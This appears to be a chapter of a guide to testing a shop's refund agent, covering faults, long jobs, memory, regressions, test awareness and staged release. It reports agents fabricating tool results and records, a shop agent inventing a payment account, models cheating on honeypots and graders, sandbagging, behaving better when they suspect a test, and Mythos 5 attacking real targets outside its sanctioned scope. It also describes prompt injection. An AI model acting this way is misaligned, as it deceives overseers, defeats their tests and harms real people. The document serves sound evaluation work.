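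A few 2026 studies offer partial evidence on newer models. *LEAF* (2026) tested agents that control robots. It repeated attempts at tasks the agent had failed, giving the same feedback each time. Both runs in a pair had the same outcome in 54 of 60 pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 52 of 72 for Sonnet 5.5. Agreement between runs is only a rough guide to reliability, because two runs also agree when both fail.

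*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each and compared the tool calls. The sequence of tools was quite stable, with an average score of 0.87 out of 1, but the arguments varied more, at 0.69. Much of this variation was in search terms, date formats and the phrasing of messages, which may be harmless. A different order number in a refund call would be harmful, so the shop should measure the consistency of those arguments separately.

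### Difficult customers and silent faults

Other researchers have tried harsher disturbances than Rabanser and colleagues did, and the agents did worse. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) changed the personas of simulated users while keeping the tasks intact. In telecom support, GPT-5.4's success rate fell by 25 points, with a 95% range from 12 to 39. Six other agents lost between 13 and 40 points there. In retail, the closest domain to the shop's, GPT-5.4 lost 7 points, but the range ran from a gain of 6 to a loss of 20, so the test doesn't establish that the personas had any effect. Because the method is designed to uncover weaknesses, its results are probably closer to how agents perform in bad conditions than in average ones.

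Faults also look more serious when the agent has to deal with them itself. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a test that runs real operating-system commands and interferes with chosen calls, either once or persistently. Agents sometimes invented the result they had failed to get, even when an error message was visible. Silent faults, such as a tool returning only part of a list, are even harder to handle because the agent has no error message to react to.

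Telling an agent to reflect on its mistakes does not reliably help. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* draws this conclusion from its own tests and cites *ReliabilityBench* (2026), where an agent design with built-in reflection was less robust than a plain one under a combination of disturbances. A bigger model may not help either, judging by the subtitle of *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". Rabanser and colleagues' study, by contrast, reported near-perfect fault scores, and the retries are a likely reason for the difference.

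### Disturbing the refund agent

The shop can build its own disturbance test from faults its staff have already seen. Each one needs a correct reaction that a grader can recognise:

| Disturbance | Correct reaction | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A payment goes through, but the confirmation times out | Look up the payment status before doing anything else | A second refund |
| The look-up returns one of the customer's two orders, without an error | Ask about the order the customer mentions but the list lacks | A refund for the wrong kettle, or a refusal |
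| The order database is down for the whole run | Tell the customer and pass the ticket to staff | An invented order number or delivery date |
| The delivery date changes format | Apply the 30-day rule to the correct date | A wrong decision |
| The customer writes in fragments, with typos | Make the same decision as before | A different decision |

The agent should handle each request several times with the disturbance and several times without it, so that the shop can compare the two success rates for each request. The harness should retry a failed call only if it would also do so in live use. Otherwise, it should leave the fault for the agent to handle. The shop should also check the traces to confirm that the agent met the fault, because a run in which it never called the broken tool is not evidence of robustness.

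A test can create faults far more often than they occur in practice, which reduces the number of runs needed, but the shop then has to adjust the results for how often the faults really occur. Suppose the payment confirmation times out on 1% of requests, and the agent pays twice in 30% of the test runs where this happens. With 2,000 requests a month, the shop can expect six double refunds. If the payment tool enforces a status look-up before every repeat payment, the expected number falls to nearly zero, whatever the model does.

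Hostile content needs a separate test. Text that a tool returns, such as a web page, an email or a customer's attachment, may contain instructions that an outsider has planted to make the agent act against its operator's wishes. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave these attacks, known as prompt injection, out of their study. Model developers test for them, and Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 resists them better than Opus 4.6. The arithmetic for ordinary faults doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker who finds something that works will repeat it, whereas the rate of time-outs doesn't depend on how the agent reacts. Attacks that succeed 1% of the time in a test could therefore succeed much more often in use. The shop should give the agent only the access and payment authority that the current request requires, and treat any successful attack in testing as a severe failure.

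## Testing long jobs, memory and changes after release

Most agent tests last minutes, begin with an empty memory and cover a single version of the agent. The shop's refund agent will work for months. It may get longer jobs, it will collect notes about customers, and someone will eventually change its model or instructions. The shop needs long test runs for the longer jobs, series of linked conversations for the notes, and repeats of old tests after a change.

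### Repairing errors over 100 steps

Suppose the shop also has the agent compare a month's refunds with the bank statement, a job of 100 steps. At 99% per step it gets through all of them 37% of the time, if it never repairs an error. If it repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do damage, and each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of finishing $t$ steps correctly is

$$\left(1-(1-p)(1-r)\right)^t$$

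Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired 55% of their errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. At those rates, the 100-step job would succeed 64% and 51% of the time, respectively. To succeed 95% of the time, the agent would have to repair about 95% of its errors.

The formula leaves out the extra steps a repair takes and the harm it may not undo. For example, noticing a payment to the wrong customer doesn't bring the money back. A tester can measure repair directly by planting an error partway through the job, such as a duplicated line in the statement at step 20, and recording how often the agent finds it and how many steps that takes.

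Checkpoints help too. If the agent restarts the whole job after any error, it needs 273 steps on average to get one clean run of 100. If it checks its work every 25 steps and redoes only the faulty part, it needs about 129. This assumes the checks add no steps and catch every error, and that the agent can undo faulty work.

### What a 27-hour horizon promises

METR expresses the length of job an agent can handle as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.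 METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. That paper attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of its 27-hour tasks. METR's original method assumes that the chance of success depends on human time $t$ and the horizon $h$ like this:

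$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$, a value chosen only for illustration, the agent would reach 80% on tasks of just under seven hours. It would reach 98%, the shop's limit of four errors in 200, only on tasks of about half an hour. The hours are also a person's hours, so the figure doesn't mean that the agent can run unattended for 27 hours.

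A time horizon also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Taken at face value, the 46% implies a horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's research work, far below METR's 27 hours. The two figures don't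 conflict, because they come from different agents and tasks.

The horizons themselves are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people take on them instead of timing someone. METR has since added longer tasks, but human times remain a weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

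Equal proportional increases in the horizon aren't equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

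The shop can use the method without the headline number. It can time its staff on a range of its own jobs, group the jobs by length and report the agent's success rate in each group.

### Project Vend, from an office fridge to a three-year lease

Unlike METR's tasks, running a business has no set end. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. By March 2025, according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was running it under the name Claudius. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' staff restocked it. The agent's full history wouldn't fit in its context window, so it kept balances and plans in notes.

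The agent lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

An employee questioned the agent's 25% staff discount because 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed and said it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Researchers use the term goal drift for an agent moving away from a goal or rule over a long run when nobody has changed that goal or rule. On the night of 31 March, the agent began to present itself as a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after writing in its notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never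 took place. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase, in which the shop's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. In one message, it reported $408.75 in revenue for the day and $2,649.20 toward a quarterly target of $15,000, but miscalculated the remaining gap by $63.55.

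Under Cash, the chief executive, discounts fell by about 80%. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suspects the business began to make money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. One of the most effective changes was making the agent look up prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

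People could still trick the agent if they tried. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee intervened. Kapoor and colleagues note that Wall Street Journal reporters got it to give everything away when they took over the testing.

Kapoor and colleagues count Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, as the third phase. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop opened in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that by August the shop had made sales but no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a summary of a local reporter's visit in September, reports that the shop was still losing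 money.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm isn't doing better. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days its agent's token costs match or exceed its revenue.

In the latest experiment, which was much shorter, newer models did no better. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon $1,000 for each of five online businesses that they had to start. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, but it sold nothing. Ranking by profit over three days rewards an agent for doing very little, much as τ-bench once rewarded an agent that did nothing.

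These losses are weaker evidence than they look, because no person ran a similar shop or café for comparison, and many human owners also lose money in their first months. The traces are more informative than the financial results, because inventing a payment account is a mistake in any business.

To look for drift, the shop could put the same request, about a kettle delivered 31 days ago, at positions 1, 100 and 300 of one continuous run, with pleading customers in between. It could then repeat all the requests in separate conversations. If the agent becomes more lenient only in the continuous run, starting a fresh conversation for each customer should fix most of the problem, though the agent's notes would still carry over.

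### Notes that outlive the conversation

Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs' staff eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna would have passed a test that only checked whether the policy was in storage.

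Other notes are false from the start. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as procured when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. A later conversation that relied on those notes would have contained the same error, with no sign of it.

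A note can also become false after the agent writes it. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 45, an old note that a customer is "too late for a refund" could lead the agent to refuse a valid request. And the agent can reveal a correct note to the wrong person. If two family members share an email address, the agent might greet one of them with the other's medical reason for returning a kettle, which the shop would count as a severe failure.

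Ordinary tests miss all of this because the tester wipes the environment before each run. A memory test has to span at least two conversations, with other customers' requests in between. The shop could run the second conversation in three ways: with no notes, with the notes the agent wrote during the first conversation, and with correct notes written by an employee. If the success rates were 88%, 90% and 96%, the agent's own notes would add two points, and better notes could add six more. If the agent does worse with its own notes than with none, the shop should switch the memory off.

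The tester can also plant three notes in the agent's memory: one outdated, one false and one from another customer's file. The agent should check the first two against the policy and the order database. The software should never return the third, so if it does, the harness is at fault, however the model uses the note. The test should also include a memory as full as it will be after six months, because finding one note among five is easy.

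### Measuring what an agent learns on the job

Keeping a history can also improve an agent's work. *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research team, tests this within single runs of at least 12 hours. Its 134 tasks, in fields such as software, science and office work, take experts 57 hours on average. The agent works in one container and submits its results to another, where a hidden grader scores them and returns feedback. The grader also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent these scores, so the researchers can follow progress between submissions.

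Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempted each task three times. Averaged over all tasks, each model's score followed a simple curve very closely:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^\beta}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling the score approaches, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half of that ceiling. If $t_{\text{mid}}$ were two hours and $\beta$ were 1, the agent would reach 86% of its ceiling after 12 hours and 92% after 24. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within one point out of 100. The researchers also found that agents did better with one continuous run than with independent restarts, and that learning speed doubled about every three months across models released since September 2025.

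The curve is smooth because it averages over tasks. On individual tasks, scores stalled for hours, jumped or fell back. The curve is also fitted to the best score so far, which can't fall, so it doesn't show when an agent finds a good method and later abandons it. For the shop, the score on the latest requests is the one to track.

### A different agent under the same name

Anthropic changed Claudius's model twice, rewrote its instructions and added tools, all under the same name. Anthropic says there was no sharp division between the phases, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Commercial products also change under the same name, usually with less publicity.

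A small change in any part of the system can alter what the refund agent does. A new model may apply "within 30 days of delivery" more strictly than the old one. Adding a prompt instruction to give shorter answers may lead the agent to leave out the reason for a refusal. If the order look-up starts listing the newest order first, an agent that tended to pick the first kettle now picks a different one. The company that hosts the model can also change its servers in ways the shop can't see.

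Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes such a case. After users had complained for weeks that Claude was getting worse, the company found three overlapping faults in its infrastructure. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August and, after a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The other two affected how the servers picked each next word, and one of them put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

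Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. It admits that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. This ability makes long jobs possible, but it also helped hide the faults from the tests. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, which made the complaints look inconsistent.

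A small test set could easily have missed the problem too. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, 200 test runs have a 20% chance of including no failures. An average over all requests also hid how badly some users were affected, because a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests go there too. About 30% of those using Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic responded by promising to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

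### A regression routine for the refund agent

A regression test repeats old tests to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. For the refund agent, the routine could have five parts:

1. Pin the versions. The shop requests a dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the newest one. It stores the prompt, tool descriptions, harness code and settings together under a single version number.
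2. Keep a regression set. This contains routine refunds, every failure the shop has fixed, some memory tests and a few long jobs. It should change slowly, because a score on new cases can't be compared with last month's.
3. Run it every week and before every change. At 5 cents a run, 200 cases cost $10 plus grading. The weekly test should use the same connection and servers as customers' requests, at varying hours.
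4. Compare the old and new versions case by case.
5. Keep the old version ready, and decide in advance which results will bring it back.

Pinning fixes the model but not the provider's servers, and providers withdraw old models. When METR (2026) moved its time-horizon tests to new tasks and new software, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The shop should therefore save the full traces and end states of its old runs. METR's estimates for the 14 models also shifted somewhat, mostly within the earlier margins of error. When the shop changes the test, it has to run the old agent again before comparing results.

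*Comparing case by case.* Suppose the old version fails 6 of 200 cases and the new one fails 14. As two separate scores, the difference is 4 points with a standard error of 2.2, which could be chance. Now suppose that four of the failures are the same in both versions. That leaves $b = 10$ cases that only the old version passed and $c = 2$ that only the new one passed. With $n$ cases in total, the standard error of the difference is

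$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or 1.7 points. If the versions were equally good, 12 changed results would split as unevenly as ten to two only about 4% of the time. The ten cases also give the developer something to read.

Changed results alone don't prove that a new version is better or worse. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every request would give different results on about 36 of 200 cases if the shop ran it twice. Running the old version twice first helps show how many results change by chance. The shop can then check whether the new version's changes go more often in one direction than the other. A single comparison would often miss a decline of two points, or 40 more errors a month, so the shop should also add up the weekly results. Some declines will still appear first in live cases and customers' complaints.

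Going back to the old version doesn't remove the notes that the new one may have spent three weeks writing, and the old version will read them. The shop should record which version wrote each note so that it can remove the faulty version's notes when it goes back.

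## When the agent recognises that it is being tested

The shop's tests all rely on the assumption that the refund agent treats simulated customers the way it would treat real ones. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in an evaluation, can make that assumption false. If the agent follows the refund policy only because it suspects a test, 200 clean runs don't show how it will treat real customers.

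The size of the problem depends on how much more often the agent suspects a test during testing than in live use, and on how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. Let $s_T$ and $s_L$ be the shares of test cases and live cases that the agent takes for a test. Let $q_1$ be its rate of violations when it suspects a test and $q_0$ its rate when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike, the live rate exceeds the test rate by

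$$(s_T - s_L)(q_0 - q_1)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the refund agent suspects a test in 95% of test cases and 5% of live ones, and that it breaks a rule in 0.2% of cases when it suspects a test and 2% when it doesn't. Its violation rate is then about 0.3% in testing and 1.9% in use, or 38 violations a month instead of the six expected from testing. It would also have a 42% chance of completing 300 test runs without a violation, after which the shop would wrongly conclude that the rate in use was below 1%.

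The gap between an agent's behaviour in tests and in deployment disappears if the agent never recognises a test, or if recognising one doesn't change its behaviour. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

### Voiced suspicion, internal recognition and changed behaviour

Voiced suspicion is the easiest to measure, because a person or a model judge can count the traces in which the agent wrote that it might be in a test. This count misses recognition the agent didn't write down. Evaluators can also show a model a finished trace and ask whether it comes from a test, but this measures what the model can detect when asked, not what it considered during the run. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore measured voiced suspicion and prompted detection separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

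Finding evidence that a model internally recognises a test requires access to its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of six models. For every model, a probe could tell test prompts from deployment prompts. Given one of each, the best probe rated the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, a probe may be responding to exam-like wording, so its success doesn't prove that the model has anything like a belief that it is being tested. An adopter that rents a model through a provider's interface can't run this measurement, because it can't access the activations.

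Neither kind of evidence establishes that the agent acted differently. To show that, an evaluator has to change the agent's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task fixed, or compare test results with live behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

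### Current figures

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Only 4% of cases are left to show how the model behaves without that suspicion, so there is almost no natural comparison group.

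Anthropic's system card for the same model reports a lower figure for a narrower measure. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts reached the scoring threshold, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card doesn't estimate how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

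OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra likewise reports more signs of awareness in the model than in its predecessor. But rates of voiced suspicion haven't risen with every release. The news site Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found voiced suspicion in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean less awareness or just less writing about it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a rise among Chinese models from near zero to almost the US level within a few months.

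*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much from its tests about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Experiments that change the belief

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested six models on long agent tasks in which something calls for caution, such as a warning or a restriction. They compared the models' choices with comparable choices in live use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, whereas most people worry that models will do better in tests than in live use.

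Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation raised the success rate substantially, while telling it a wrong objective lowered the rate. The gap between tests and live use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might well bypass a restriction to finish the task.

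These results should be treated with caution because live cases are never exactly comparable with test cases and may have been easier. The null result for the plain announcement is also hard to interpret, because the agents may already have recognised the test and so learned nothing new from the announcement.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more familiar result from a small experiment on Anthropic's models. peralice gave the models a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hints at the objective as well as disclosing the test, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls the work very tentative,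 and chose this line from several in an earlier experiment because it seemed the most telling.

peralice's other observation is more worrying for anyone who relies on honeypots. Across a whole set of them, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated anyway. The low rate may partly reflect how easy honeypots are to recognise.

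Researchers have also edited the model's reasoning directly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing thoughts about being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that inserting them reduced it. Knecht and colleagues found that such edits had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, according to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so both results may be right, but a developer can't assume that either effect size applies to their own agent.

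Another method, called steering, changes the model's activations instead of the text. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This shows that steering can work, though the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model themselves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes other work in which steering changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

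### When the agent decides that nobody is real

An agent that recognises a test may behave better, but it can also behave worse, because it may treat actions in a simulation as harmless. In a cybersecurity test at AISI in summer 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and was supposed to attack only a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

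Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

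That advice seems right for deciding whether a problem exists, but as Hsu and Arnesen's comparison shows, a bad test result still doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in live use. Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

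### Tests rebuilt from past traffic

Taking tasks from real use isn't enough to keep an agent from recognising a test. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports, yet GPT-5.2 identified every one of about 3,000 SWE-bench runs as a test. In its reasoning about such cases, it cited the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

OpenAI has therefore tried to keep the format as well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested its method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The method starts with a random sample of recent conversations from which software has removed identifying details. It cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the counts serve as a forecast. After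 release, the same graders examine real traffic so the company can see how far off the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues compared three measures of awareness in GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model judged whether each finished run was a test. For the other two, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for any stated suspicion that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the oversight works.

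| Source of the runs | Judged a test | Voiced suspicion | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Rebuilt traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (a maths competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Rebuilt traffic was nearly indistinguishable from real traffic on the first measure, and close on the other two. (The 5% of real conversations that the model took for tests were largely homework and users trying out the model.)

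The forecasts were useful but uneven. In 13 comparisons where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction 12 times. Prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave predicted it seven times. For GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the live software, which better engineering could reduce.

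Like the shop's random sample, rebuilt traffic can miss rare failures, such as a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. It also can't cover uses that only a new model makes possible. Tests written to provoke rare failures help to find them, but contrived temptations are the tests that models recognise most easily.

Outside evaluators don't have access to the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. That is accurate enough to find the more common problems, at least in chat.

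### Scoring how real a test looks

As with the shop's replayed requests, rebuilding an agent's traffic is difficult because the files and services behind the tool calls have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

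To measure realism, a judge model was given the real continuation of a session and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. The realism score is the share of pairs in which it picked the simulation, so 50% means it couldn't tell them apart. The score was 11.6% when the tool simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% when it had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

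A realism score depends on the judge, which here was based on GPT-5.4, and a newer model might detect differences that it missed. The score also weights all flaws equally, although a slightly wrong time stamp may not affect the agent's behaviour while a payment system that never fails might. Realism is best treated as a reason to trust a test a little more, and a comparison with live behaviour can then show whether that trust was justified.

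### Why conduct is affected more than skill

Knowing that a maths problem comes from a test doesn't help a model solve it. But a test of conduct measures which action a model chooses, such as paying without the postcode check or asking for the postcode first. The model can usually do either, so its belief about who is watching can change its choice without any change in ability.

The figures for GPT-5.2 fit this. The model recognised AIME problems as a test almost every time, but it reasoned about the oversight in only 1.5% of them, compared with more than 60% in the tests for scheming and reward hacking. The coding benchmark SWE-bench falls in between at 29%, probably because the model can speculate about the hidden tests.

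A model that recognises a skill test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or look for the answers. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers to BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, instead of doing the research. Evaluators can check the trace for copied answers, but they can't tell from a polite, rule-abiding run whether the agent would have behaved that way unobserved.

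### Checking the refund agent

The shop can't inspect its model's activations, but it can check whether describing the test to the agent changes its behaviour. It could run its 200 cases once as they are and once with an added line saying that the run tests compliance with the refund policy. If the agent makes 12 serious errors without the line and four with it (invented figures), its behaviour depends on what it is told the run is measuring, and the shop shouldn't rely on the lower count when deciding whether to release it. If the results don't change, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised the test both times.

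A realism score helps to separate those explanations. The shop shows a recent model 100 pairs of traces, each with one real and one simulated request, and asks it to pick the real one and give its reasons. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model picks the simulated one. If the score is only 20%, the shop can use the model's reasons to decide what to fix, such as customers who always write in full sentences, order numbers that run from 1 to 200, or a payment system with "sandbox" in its replies. A score between 40% and 60% would be consistent with guessing, since the standard error with 100 pairs is five percentage points.

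Protecting customers' privacy can also introduce such cues. If the shop replaces every name with "Test Customer", the agent can tell that it is being tested, so the replacements should look like ordinary names and addresses. The shop should also keep the same graders and criteria after release, because the error rates in testing and in live use are comparable only if they are measured the same way.

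## Moving from the test environment to live use

The shop can release the refund agent in four stages, each giving it more control over real money, to find out how it handles problems missing from its tests. First, in shadow mode, the agent works on live requests, but the harness records its proposed actions without carrying them out. Next, an employee approves or rejects the agent's suggestions. The agent then acts alone on a small share of requests, and finally on most of them.

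As with its pass marks, the shop should decide beforehand what moves the agent up a stage and what sends it back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow periods for high-risk uses, and limited rollouts with predefined stopping criteria where the output directly influences what users do. The shop's plan might look like this (all numbers invented):

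| Stage | What the shop measures | Moves up if | Goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, one month | Errors in a random 200 of the 2,000 requests; runs that stop because data is missing | At most 4 serious errors, no severe failure, under 5% of runs stopped | More than 4 serious errors or any severe failure: back to the test environment |
| Approved suggestions, one month | Errors in a new random 200; share of planted errors that staff catch; staff time | At most 4 serious errors, no severe failure, staff catch at least 80% | More than 4 serious errors or any severe failure: back to shadow mode |
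| Limited live action, three months, 200 requests a month | Errors in all 600 requests; complaints; repeat contacts | At most 12 serious errors, no severe failure, no more complaints than staff get | 5 serious errors in a week or any severe failure: back to approval |
| Wider release | Errors in a monthly sample; complaints; staff corrections | (last stage) | An alarm: the affected kind of request goes back to approval |

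If a result meets neither condition, the stage continues for another month.

### Shadow mode

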